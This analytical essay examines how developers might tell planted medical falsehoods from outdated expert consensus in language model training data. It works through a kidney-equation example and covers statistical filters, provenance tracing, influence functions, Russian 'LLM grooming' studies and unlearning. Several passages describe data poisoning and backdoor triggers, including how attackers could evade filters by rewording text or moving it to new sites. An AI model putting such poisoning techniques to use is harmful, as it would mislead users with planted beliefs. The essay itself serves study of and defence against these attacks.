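Most of the advice in these benchmarks was reasonable when it was written. In Vladika and colleagues' data, 237 of the 512 verdicts that changed went from "not enough information" to a definite verdict, and 160 went the other way. Only the remaining 115, or 22%, switched between "supported" and "refuted". Similarly, 541 of the 1,709 guideline revisions added new advice, while less than 9% removed or replaced existing advice.

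One of Guan and colleagues' examples concerns rectal cancer that seems to have disappeared after initial treatment. In 2021, Spanish cancer societies advised doctors to reserve monitoring without surgery mainly for clinical trials, because long-term evidence was lacking. By 2025, the results of monitoring looked comparable to those of surgery, and the societies told doctors to offer it. A model that repeats the 2021 advice is out of date, although the committee made no mistake in writing it.

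These benchmarks therefore measure how well models keep up with changes in medical guidelines. Correcting a harmful belief may be a different task, because the belief often comes with an explanation that can persist after the advice changes. A model could learn the 2021 kidney equation and still tell users that Black patients have more creatinine because they have more muscle. The false story about arson arrests in Australia similarly outlasted its false number.

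The benchmarks also treat the latest guideline or review as the correct answer. In 2010, such a test would have marked down a model that warned against the European advice on beta blockers.

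## Detecting each kind of error

A filter that removed unusual claims about beta blockers from training data in 2010 would have removed both invented rumours and the true warning that the drugs could raise the risk of death after surgery, because both contradicted official advice. The text alone may not contain any difference that a detector could use to tell a planted falsehood from a new correction.

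### The same documents in two worlds

Take all the documents on some medical question. Let P be the distribution of the majority's text, Q the distribution of the minority's text, and ε the minority's share. A document picked at random then comes from the mixture:

M = (1 − ε)P + εQ

In one possible world, P is true and someone planted Q. In another, P is a consensus error and Q is the correction. If the documents are word for word the same, M is the same in both worlds, so any rule that uses only the text must choose the majority claim, P, with the same probability r in both. The rule is right with probability r in the first world and 1 − r in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so no rule can be right more than half the time in both worlds. Collecting more documents does not help, because they also come from M.

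Suppose 1,000 documents discuss why Black patients have more creatinine at a given GFR. 950 attribute the difference to muscle, and 50 reply that muscle accounts for little of it. Measurements support the 50, but suppose instead that muscle were the reason and somebody had planted the same 50 documents. The table shows how many of the remaining documents are false after two simple filters.

| | Muscle is the reason, 50 documents planted | Muscle is not the reason, 50 documents correct |
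|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |
| Remove the minority | 0 of 950 (0%) | 950 of 950 (100%) |
| Remove the majority | 50 of 50 (100%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

Filtering out minority claims removes all the planted falsehoods when the majority is right, but it also removes every correction when the majority is wrong. In the second case, an ideal predictor that gave the right answer 5% of the time before filtering would never give it afterward. A filter that removed the majority claim instead would let anyone overturn a fact by publishing a few documents against it.

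A developer may still have good reason to side with the majority. If the majority is right in 99 of every 100 disagreements this lopsided, the outlier filter is right 99% of the time, but it fails in every case where the consensus is wrong.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues make a related argument about image classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). They built a backdoor by pasting hats onto training pictures of cats, so that adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the classifier's answer towards "cat". The altered pictures looked plausible and their labels were correct. Ordinary training data can have the same effect without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier answer "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the clean data or about the attack. Some defences assume that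 planted examples form a separate cluster inside the network, and others assume that the trigger is small. Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which an extra example changes the model most. They mention that pictures of a rare dog breed also have a strong effect. By the same reasoning, a method like theirs could mistake a correct paper on a rare disease for a planted one.

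Filters can also miss real poison when it is a small minority. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on 100 planted examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. Most versions of these filters found none of the planted examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of poison caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

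### Why robust statistics needs an accurate majority

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay reasonably accurate when some of the data are bad. Its classic model, which Huber proposed in 1964, is the same mixture. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) considers a stronger adversary, who inspects the data and replaces a share ε of them, less than half, with anything.

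The median shows why. Suppose three laboratories measure a patient's GFR as 58, 60 and 61, and two forged reports say 200. The median of the five is 61, which is close to the truth. If three of the five reports are forged, the median becomes 200. *List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time* (2020) points out that no single estimate can withstand bad data once it makes up half of the total. At exactly half, the bad data can be a shifted copy of the good data, and no one can tell from the numbers which copy is the original.

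When less than half the data is bad, the damage is limited but does not vanish, even with unlimited data. Diakonikolas and Kane prove this by taking two worlds with different true averages and adding different bad data to each until the combined datasets are identical. This is possible when the total variation distance between the two true distributions, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is at most ε ÷ (1 − ε), where ε is the fraction of bad data. With 5% bad data, the limit is 0.053. If GFR follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, true averages 2.6 points apart can then produce the same data. For a yes-or-no question on which all accurate documents agree, the distance between a "yes" world and a "no" world is 1, so they can produce the same data only if ε is at least one half. A majority vote therefore gives the right answer as long as accurate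 documents outnumber the rest.

Robust statistics avoids the mixture argument by assuming that most of the data is good, which rules out the second world, where 95% is bad. Researchers often call this assumption an honest majority, but the mathematics works only if the majority is right. All 950 authors who gave muscle as the reason may have been honest but wrong.

The usual trust in expert agreement rests on the same assumption. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, trace it to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If 101 doctors judge independently and each is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 98% of the time. That falls to about 2% if each is right with probability 0.4 because they all learned from the same misleading evidence. Adding more doctors moves these figures closer to 100% and 0%.

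One alternative to a plain vote is *truth discovery*, methods that estimate how reliable each source is and weight its answers accordingly, so a minority answer can win. In an example from *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), three sources disagree about a birthplace, and the method selects Hawaii, which only one of them gave, because that source is more reliable on other questions.

But these methods often infer reliability from agreement. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019) scores each person by their average distance from everyone else, on the principle that good workers resemble each other while "each bad worker is bad in her own way". In the creatinine example, an author who gives the muscle explanation disagrees with 5% of the others, and a dissenter disagrees with 95%. If the method scored authors on this question alone, it would rank the 50 dissenters as the least reliable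 sources in the collection.

Training is similarly vulnerable to predictable errors. In a further experiment, Krestnikov kept the same possible wrong answers and changed only how one was chosen. When the model could learn which wrong answer would appear, the correct answer's share fell from 5 points above an even split to 7 points below it. A shared error is predictable in this sense, whether a committee taught it or an attacker planted it.

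### Several answers and a few trusted facts

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study what can be learned when most of the data may be bad. The first of their two approaches is *list-decodable learning*, in which the algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate.

For a question with a few distinct answers, this is easy. Let α be the smallest share that the accurate documents might have, and list every answer whose share is at least α. The shares add up to 1, so at most 1/α answers can qualify. If α is 5%, the list has at most 20 items, and in the creatinine example it has two. Numerical answers are harder because bad data can be close to the good data and difficult to tell apart from them. Charikar and colleagues reason that bad data near the truth can shift an estimate only slightly, while bad data far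 from it form a separate cluster, which adds another item to the list.

Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, calculated the price of precision when the data follow a bell curve in many dimensions. A list of roughly 1/α items may contain nothing closer to the truth than about √log(1/α) standard deviations. To bring the error down to δ, the list needs roughly this many items:

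exp(log²(1/α) ÷ δ²)

The formula leaves out a constant in the exponent. If that constant were 1 and α were 5%, reducing the error to one standard deviation would take about 8,000 candidates, and reducing it to half a standard deviation would take about four quadrillion. Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of growth is unavoidable. A list is therefore practical for handling the question "is muscle the reason?" but poor for recovering a long set of coefficients.

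In *semi-verified learning*, Charikar and colleagues' second approach, the learner also receives a small set of carefully checked data, which can be used to choose from the list. About log(m) checked points are enough to choose among m candidates, so even a long list may need only a few. One decisive fact is enough to choose between two candidates. If each check is only 80% reliable and the checks are independent, a majority of five picks the right candidate 94% of the time. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) extends guarantees of this kind to classification tasks in which most of the people labelling the data are adversaries.

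Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, show how a few checked facts can identify reliable sources. Each source answers r yes-or-no questions, chosen at random from a large set, and a share α of the sources are reliable but make independent mistakes with probability p. The other sources can answer however they like. Nearly all the correct answers are recoverable if:

α > 1 ÷ (2 − 2p)^r

If reliable sources make no mistakes and each source answers one question, the reliable sources must be a majority. If each answers five questions, the reliable share only has to exceed 1/32, or about 3.1%, because five answers have 32 possible patterns and the correct one will then appear more often than chance allows. A reliable minority of 5% is therefore enough. If reliable sources get 10% of answers wrong, a 5% minority needs six questions. Below the threshold, the unreliable sources can arrange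 their answers so that every pattern is equally common, and the data then contain no information about which one is correct.

This method looks promising for medicine because a textbook answers thousands of questions, though the method also needs an enormous number of sources, which medicine may not have. A planted website that is wrong about one drug may be wrong about others, so checking a few facts could expose it. But a consensus error appears in sources that are right about almost everything else. If developers checked 100 facts about the kidney, the textbooks that give the muscle explanation would pass nearly every test. Meister and Valiant assume that reliable sources make their mistakes independently, which isn't true of a profession that learned from the same textbooks. To expose the error, developers would have to check at least one fact that bears on the disputed claim.

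### Dates and sudden appearance

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) bases a defence on the fact that an attacker can write any number of documents but cannot publish them in the past. It measures an attack by its earliness, how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and its duration, the time between the first and last planted documents. The defence trains a separate model on each period's data and combines the predictions of the most recent models by vote.

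The defense was tested on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, where the task was to predict which section of the site each headline came from. In one version, 24 models voted, each trained on a single month of data. If all 24 agree, an attacker who controls the last 11 months can change only 11 votes and loses by 13 to 11, however many documents he plants. Real votes are closer than this, but for a sizeable share of headlines the answer was still provably safe against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The defense reduced accuracy only slightly, although a single model was only 54% accurate to begin with.

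The same vote would delay a genuine correction. If the text on some question switched completely to the right answer in one month, the old answer would keep winning for a year, until 13 of the 24 models had learned the new one. Real corrections spread more slowly. If only 5% of each month's documents contain the correction, every monthly model will probably prefer the old answer, and the vote will never change. The method can also calculate how long an attacker must have been active to produce a given answer. A belief that doctors have taught every month for 20 years would get the strongest possible certificate, since no short attack could have produced it.

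The sudden appearance of a disease name is still a useful warning sign. "Bixonimania" had no history before spring 2024, and a filter could have held back any disease name whose first documents were a few weeks old. The name "COVID-19" was also new in February 2020, but hospitals in many countries were soon reporting patients. A new name can justify a delay while someone looks for independent reports like these.

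Dates are only as reliable as the records they come from. Wang and Feizi suggest using the date on which a collector first saw a document, which is harder to forge than a date printed on the page. Each passage on a page should have its own date, because an attacker can edit an old encyclopedia article or comment on an old news story.

### Authors, copying and citations

A few people can produce many documents. Wang and Feizi note that a single attacker can pose as many users, and Graf and colleagues describe how planted comments could spread across thousands of websites with unrelated owners. Counting websites therefore overstates how many independent sources support a claim.

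Copying inflates an honest consensus too. If the errors of any two documents in a group have a correlation of ρ, then n documents are worth only this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a modest correlation of ρ = 0.1, the 950 documents that give the muscle explanation count as about 10 independent ones, and the 50 that reject it count as 8 or 9, so most of the majority's advantage disappears. But if one person wrote all 50, ρ for that group is 1 and they count as a single document. The comparison therefore depends on ρ, and estimating it requires evidence about who copied whom.

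Coordination alone is weak evidence of poisoning, because official corrections are also coordinated. The two American organizations behind the new kidney equation announced it jointly, and any website that repeated the announcement made it look more like a campaign.

Citation history has a similar drawback. Planted claims tend to have shallow histories. Every mention of bixonimania, for example, led back to the same small group of blog posts and preprints. But a correction also has a shallow history in its first years. Checking where the citations end is more useful. If hundreds of papers give the muscle explanation and their references lead only to other papers that assert it, the number of papers adds little evidence. Fraud limits this test, since citations of the DECREASE trials did end in what looked like patient data.

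Authors' predictions of what other people believe may also be informative. McCoy and Prelec show that when the majority may be wrong, votes alone cannot identify the truth, but votes combined with predictions of other people's votes sometimes can. In their example, 80% of people receive a clue pointing to answer A if A is true, and 70% receive it even if B is true. If B is true, 70% vote for A and the majority is wrong. But people who know these rates will predict, on average, that about 75% will choose A. A gets fewer votes than predicted, so the method chooses B.

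Medical writing contains some predictions of this kind. A dissenter often begins by explaining what most doctors believe, while an author who repeats the standard view may not know that anyone disagrees. But McCoy and Prelec's method relies on sincere answers, and an attacker can also begin with "most doctors believe". *KEPo* (2026) found that planted claims could mislead a model when they were presented as updates to older knowledge.

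### What a reference check can catch

A *reference check* tests a claim against a guideline, database or knowledge graph that the developer takes to be correct. It is often the best defence against planted falsehoods. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes a system that screens documents before a chatbot uses them to answer questions. Checking whether passages supported or contradicted each other raised no false alarms but caught little of the poisoned text on its own. Other signals caught more, but the system could not detect attacks that changed a fact in place, such as swapping one name for another, because these leave no trace in the wording. Adjusting the system's thresholds did not help. The paper concludes that finding such changes requires outside knowledge, for instance from a structured database.

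A medical database can supply that knowledge. If an attacker changes a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg in otherwise perfect prose, comparing the dose with the official one will expose the change. The check works because the attacker hasn't altered the database.

A consensus error usually appears in both the medical literature and a reference that experts or software built from it. A reference check uses both, but if the reference is a function of the literature, the check still depends only on the literature, and the mixture argument applies in full. Knowledge graphs like the one Yang and colleagues corrupted come from published papers, and guideline committees read the same papers.

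Suppose a reference is right about 98% of claims and repeats the profession's mistakes on the other 2%. A detector that relies on it will catch nearly all planted claims that contradict the correct 98%. On the other 2%, it will mark the error as true and the correction as false. A developer who tests the detector against answers from the same reference will see a perfect score. Updating the reference helps only after the experts have changed their minds, which can take years, as it did with beta blockers.

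Some references depend less on the literature than others. A death register or a database of laboratory results contains information that did not come from textbooks, so it can contradict them.

### Independent measurement

The strongest tie-breaker is a result that would be likely in one world and unlikely in the other. By Bayes' rule:

odds after the result = odds before × Pr(result | first world) ÷ Pr(result | second world)

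If a text would be identical whether the consensus is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1, and reading the text doesn't change the odds. A good measurement can have a ratio far from 1. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the consensus is right, and a measurement produces a result 20 times as likely if the consensus is wrong. The odds fall to about 5 to 1. A second, independent result of the same strength lowers them to about 1 to 4, which means the consensus is probably wrong. One such result was that adding a measure of muscle to the kidney equation barely changed its race term.

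A measurement used to test for an error must not share that error, so researchers checked pulse oximeters against arterial blood rather than other oximeters.

A measurement usually appears in a language model's training data as a sentence in a paper, and an attacker can write that sentence too. To decide between conflicting claims, developers need some assurance about how the result reached them, such as data direct from a laboratory they trust. This data is the small verified set that semi-verified learning requires. Collecting it takes money and staff time, so developers can do so for only a few disputed claims. A measurement also shows only which claim is false, not whether someone planted it or believed it. That distinction doesn't matter for a filter that only has to remove falsehoods.

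### Could a capable model judge the evidence?

In practice, real poison and real corrections are seldom identical. A good correction explains how the mistake arose, presents data and accounts for the older findings, while most poison only asserts a claim. The mixture argument proves that no rule based on text can guarantee success in every case, but a careful reader may still do well in most cases.

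This objection is right about many real cases of poisoning. The bixonimania preprints, for example, contained errors that any careful reader could have spotted. Reasoning can also show that a minority view is correct, and an attacker cannot fake a valid proof. Hsu and colleagues' reply to critics of the race coefficient rested partly on algebra, which a capable model can check for itself, regardless of who published it or how many papers disagree.

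An attacker can fake data, however. Reasoning alone can't establish whether the race term fell slightly or almost disappeared when researchers added muscle to the equation, because the answer depends on measurements. Boldt and Poldermans published trials with methods, tables and statistics, and specialists accepted them for years. A model might find impossible averages or repeated patterns in such tables, but a careful forger can avoid these, and language models have made convincing papers easier to write. As models get better at judging arguments, attackers can also use them to write better arguments.

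A model's sense of what is plausible also comes from the text it is judging. If 95% of its training documents gave the muscle explanation, the 50 dissenting papers will seem implausible to it before it weighs their evidence. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models lean towards the better-known names in multiple-choice questions, although the correct answer is often obscure. How well known a name is differs from how many documents support a claim, but a model with this bias may also undervalue minority views. Probes that look for signs of truth inside a model may have the same problem, because someone has to label the examples used to build them.

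A capable model would probably be most useful for deciding which disagreements to test with a measurement. It could read the 1,000 documents, set aside the careless forgeries, and notice that the 50 dissenting papers report a test of the muscle explanation while most of the 950 only repeat it. That would be a good reason to keep both answers in the training data and pay for an independent check, but not enough reason to delete the 950.

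Even this works only if someone has published a correction. If ε is zero, the text contains only the error, and so will any list of candidate answers drawn from it. For example, hospital records from before anyone had compared oximeter readings with arterial blood by skin colour would have given a model thousands of reassuring readings and no text disputing them.

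## Tracing each kind of error to its source

Suppose a chatbot says that Black patients need a corrected kidney estimate because they have more muscle. Software can partly trace that answer to the training documents that caused it, but it reveals little about who wrote them and nothing about who is responsible for the mistake.

### Searching for the same words

The simplest method is to search the training data for the words in the answer. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine built on a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. This puts all the places where "higher muscle mass" begins next to each other in the list. The engine can find the first and last by repeatedly halving the list, which takes just over 40 steps for five trillion tokens. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, it counted a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average.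 The index takes 7 bytes per token, or 35 terabytes for five trillion tokens.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used this engine to trace whole answers from the open model OLMo 2 to its 3.2 billion training documents. From each point in an answer, it finds the longest run of words that also appears in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual runs (about 23 for a typical answer of 458 tokens), retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds on one machine without graphics processors.

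A match shows only that the model could have learned the words from that document, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes. Exact search also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that *OLMoTrace* did badly in a test on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name broke up the matching text, and in passages longer than 15 tokens the true source no longer ranked first. A medical claim that writers have reworded thousands of times is hard to trace for the same reason. Counts are still useful for estimating which version of a claim dominates, as they were for old Cochrane reviews, but they require access to the training data, which most companies keep private.

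### Estimating what caused an answer

*Influence functions* estimate how a model's output would change if developers removed one training document and trained the model again. Actually doing this would take a separate training run for every document, so the method works from the finished model:

influence of z on q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training document and q is the output being traced. The gradient g shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's loss on a text. If the gradients for z and q point in similar directions, training on z made q more likely. H, the Hessian, describes how the average loss curves as the parameters change, and its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the loss is fairly flat. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which seldom happens in large networks. H is also far too big to use directly,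 so researchers approximate it. For a model with a billion parameters, it has a billion billion entries.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations on small models. They trained one model on a full corpus and another without the sentences that linked certain pairs of names, such as Warsaw and Poland. For the facts that only the first model learned, they checked whether the removed sentences had the highest influence scores. Among the ten top-scoring sentences for each fact, at most 35% contained both names in one corpus, and at most 26% did in Wikipedia. With one approximation, 66% of the top Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the names. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

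Not all of these are errors, because a model can learn from many mentions of Paris that "Paris" is often a good answer. But someone looking for the document that taught a model a false dose would usually have to read through a lot of loosely related text. Using larger models does not clearly solve this problem. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

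The calculations also take a lot of computing time. The project took 1,730 hours of graphics-processor time, including failed runs, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports about 5,700 hours spent checking influence estimates by retraining. Liu and colleagues consider the method impractical for trillions of tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead to "unwarranted blame".

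### A few documents or thousands

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, traces one falsehood to a single article. In January 2023 the Russian state broadcaster RT published a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. When the researchers gave the base model Llama 3.1 405B the article's opening sentence, it reproduced the rest almost word for word. They could not get the model to reproduce text from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although one of its sites had nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the wording.

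A consensus error rarely has a source like this. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents about creatinine, 950 attribute the racial difference to muscle. Deleting one of them lowers the contamination fraction from 95% to 94.995%. A developer would have to delete 901 of them to put the false explanation in the minority. By contrast, if three planted pages about a rare drug interaction compete with two correct ones, deleting one planted page lowers the fraction from 60% to 50%, and deleting all three removes the falsehood.

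Influence functions measure the effect of removing one document at a time, so they would give each of the 950 a score close to zero, and random variation between training runs could easily be larger than that. A big planted campaign can be just as hard to detect this way, since a backdoor built from 250 documents would probably still work if one were removed. But planted documents often share a website, a date or a phrase, so a developer who finds one can look for the rest and remove them together. To remove a consensus error this way, the developer would have to remove most of the profession's writing on the subject.

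Even that might not be enough. Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts that its corpus supported. A model trained without the sentences linking the names failed on 261 of these, so about 60% survived. That share may be too high, because the search missed some alternative names and the multiple-choice test allowed some lucky guesses. Still, models seem able to piece together a fact from text that never states it, and they may do the same with a medical belief that runs through a whole literature.

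### Hidden and named authors

Developers can find a document without learning who wrote it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long sequences of words shared with more than 700,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer who judged authorship by web address would have attributed most of this text to someone other than the state. The researchers could recognise it only because earlier work had identified the scripts.

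Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton SPIA (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger". A user reading a fluent answer can't tell that part of it began as a government directive.

The race coefficient is much easier to trace. The CKD-EPI group published the 2009 equation under its own name, with its data sources, method and reasons for including race, so other researchers could test them. A search for the coefficient's value, 1.159, near "eGFR" would also find many copies of the equation. The muscle explanation is harder to follow through the literature because it has no fixed wording.

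Some cases don't fit this contrast. Boldt and Poldermans signed their papers too, and bixonimania is easy to attribute only because its inventor has spoken publicly about the hoax. Oximeter manufacturers kept their calibration methods secret, although nobody has shown that they meant to mislead.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that a French government agency first exposed under the name Portal Kombat. According to ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, the network has published more than 5.8 million articles since 2014, mostly copied from pro-Russian Telegram channels. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) adds that the network relies heavily on machine translation. Researchers agree that chatbots sometimes repeat its claims but disagree about why.

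One explanation is "LLM grooming", which means publishing text in bulk so that language models will pick it up. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported for the company NewsGuard, in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, that ten leading chatbots repeated a Moscow-based network's false claims 33% of the time. They also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

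The websites fit this explanation. The Decoder reports that one has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, very few for an operation that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. DFRLab found that the English-language site gives web crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to copy in bulk. Common Crawl held 37 of those pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

The rival explanation is a *data void*, a topic that reliable sources hardly cover, so a chatbot searching the web finds little except propaganda. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025) asked 13 questions from locations in Britain and Switzerland, repeating them across four chatbots to get 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. 8% cited a Pravda website, and most of these treated the claim as unverified or disputed. Almost all the citations came from narrow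 questions that closely matched Pravda stories, not from questions about widely debunked claims.

Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers as failures even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard had a commercial interest in the result because, alongside the audit, it launched a service to protect models from such operations.

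Their test is weaker evidence against grooming than they suggest. They reason that if grooming worked, chatbots would cite Pravda on all kinds of questions. But planted text has the most effect where little other text competes with it, so a successful campaign would produce the same pattern as a data void. The researchers acknowledge that someone can create a void on purpose, for instance by inventing an event that no reputable outlet will report.

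*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), gives an example of this. Russian state-aligned sites announced the capture of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. No such capture had happened, so mainstream outlets didn't report one. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about claims with this kind of gap in coverage, and each model repeated the claim in about 70% of its answers. Many of these answers named the source or added a warning. By GDI's figures, Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. The difference from Alyukov and colleagues' 5% is probably due largely to the choice of questions, though the models also differed.

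A much larger study casts doubt on both explanations. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced, compared with 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations. Most went to open Russian state media and institutions, usually on well-documented topics, where a data void cannot be the reason. The researchers mainly blame how assistants select sources in each language.

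Most of this evidence concerns web search and reveals little about training. DFRLab could not test whether models had learned Pravda text, because most of it appeared after the training data for Llama 3.1 405B ended in December 2023. Someone probably planted text for AI systems to find, although the evidence of intent is circumstantial. When chatbots repeated it, the cause was often a "data void", meaning a lack of other coverage. The same answer can therefore result from both planting and a data void.

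### Does intent matter?

One argument for ignoring intent is that a wrong dose does the patient the same damage whether a saboteur planted it or a textbook author was careless. Waight and colleagues make a similar point about state media, whose influence on models resembles data poisoning but "does not necessarily require intent". On this view, developers should rank errors by the harm they cause, regardless of motive.

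The main reply is that an adversary, unlike a past consensus, adapts to defences. Suppose a filter removes 95% of planted documents. An attacker who needs 250 to get through can write 5,000, reword them or move them to a new website. Nobody will rewrite a 2009 kidney paper to get past a filter, so a filter that recognises the old equation today should still recognise it next year. DFRLab's audit suggests that an attacker could improve easily. A Chinese operation called Glassbridge accidentally kept most of its text out of Common Crawl because its pages load articles with JavaScript, which the crawler does not run. Its operators could fix this by redesigning the pages.

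A defence fails when the source reacts to it, and a source can react without any wish to deceive. Doctors who still believe in an old treatment may publish new papers defending it, and companies may copy an outdated formula into new software. Some planted falsehoods also have no active adversary behind them. The bixonimania team, for example, had no interest in defeating filters. Intent therefore helps to predict, roughly, whether a source will adapt, but it does not change how much harm the error has already done.

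The conditions under which texts were written also affect how strongly their agreement counts as evidence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers blocked the Pravda domains outright but filtered other Russian web text by topic. The paper argues that this text is one-sided on some subjects because laws suppress the alternatives, and not because of "organic societal consensus". A thousand articles that had to agree are weak evidence, even if each author was sincere. Agreement among a thousand kidney specialists is better evidence, though not proof, because they were free to disagree.

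An honest mistake does not always excuse the people who made it. An oximeter manufacturer that ignored Jubran and Tobin's 1990 warning may have intended no harm, but it had less excuse after the warning than before. Similarly, a developer who trained a model on the race coefficient in 2015 was following the best available guidance, but if the developer's model still recommends it in 2026, they have had five years to notice that the guidance changed.

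## Correcting each kind of error

A developer who finds a false medical claim in a model can remove the documents it came from, alter the trained model, or give the model better text to use when it answers. Researchers designed most of these remedies for text that a model doesn't need, which describes planted falsehoods but often not superseded medical beliefs.

### Filtering and retraining

The most thorough remedy is to delete the false documents and retrain the model from scratch, because a model cannot learn from documents it never sees. But retraining costs roughly as much as the original training, so developers are more likely to clean the data before building their next model.

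How well retraining works depends on how many of the planted documents the developer finds first. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) contrasts poisoning with privacy requests, in which the developer knows exactly which records to delete. After an attack, the developer may identify only some of the planted documents, and the new model learns the same trigger from the rest.

A partial clean-up helps more against an ordinary false belief than against a trigger phrase. If the training data contains 300 false documents about a drug interaction and 200 correct ones, deleting 240 of the false ones lowers the contamination fraction from 60% to 23%. A trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, so deleting 80% of them leaves the fraction at 100%, and the remaining 20% may still be enough to teach the model the planted behavior.

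Filtering out a consensus error could also delete the text that exposed it. A search for the kidney coefficient finds the 2009 equation, along with papers that tested the coefficient and explanations of why the task force dropped it.

### Machine unlearning

*Machine unlearning* tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain documents, at a fraction of the cost of retraining. One method reverses the usual training step. If θ stands for the model's parameters, L(z) for its loss on document z and η for a small step size, then:

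Training: θ ← θ − η∇L(z)

Unlearning: θ ← θ + η∇L(z)

The first step makes the document more likely, and the second makes it less likely. Other methods continue training on the remaining data, retrain only the last layers, or weaken the parameters that matter most for the unwanted documents.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and most of them on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In one attack on GPT-2, they altered 1.5% of a set of film reviews so that a trigger word would change whether the model judged a review positive. They gave each method the full list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the original computing budget. No method matched retraining across all the attacks.

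Some methods did nearly as well as retraining against certain attacks. When poison had cut the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, further training on clean data raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. The same method usually failed against attacks aimed at particular images. A standard check, which tests whether a model still responds to the deleted examples as it does to training examples, would have missed many of the failures, because most methods passed it while the effects of the poison remained.

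Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they checked only on simpler models. Poison moves the parameters further than ordinary examples do, so a small compute budget may not move them back. Poison may also move them in a direction that clean data does not affect. In that case g · v = 0, where g is the gradient on clean data and v is the shift the poison caused, and further clean training never reverses the shift.

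*Position* (2026) argues that poisoning is a particularly informative test of unlearning because the attacker wants to change the model's behaviour, not make it memorise the planted text. A document can still affect a model's behaviour after the model stops reproducing it.

None of these tests involved a consensus error, which would probably be harder to unlearn. The papers that give the muscle explanation also contain correct facts about creatinine, so an unlearning step that makes the model less likely to produce the text of those papers would damage its knowledge of those facts as well as weaken the error.

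### Editing one fact or teaching many documents

*Fact editing* changes a model's parameters directly. Parts of a network behave roughly like a lookup table, in which a matrix W turns an internal code k for a subject, such as a drug, into a code v for something the model has learned about it. The editor looks for a change Δ such that:

(W + Δ)k = v*

Here v* represents the new fact, and Δ should change the codes for other facts as little as possible. This method looks well suited to correcting a planted dose of 50 mg to 5 mg.

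Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply such edits change what a model believes. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false facts, one at a time, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then set tasks that depended on the false fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models edited with AlphaEdit, a leading method, seldom applied the false fact consistently.

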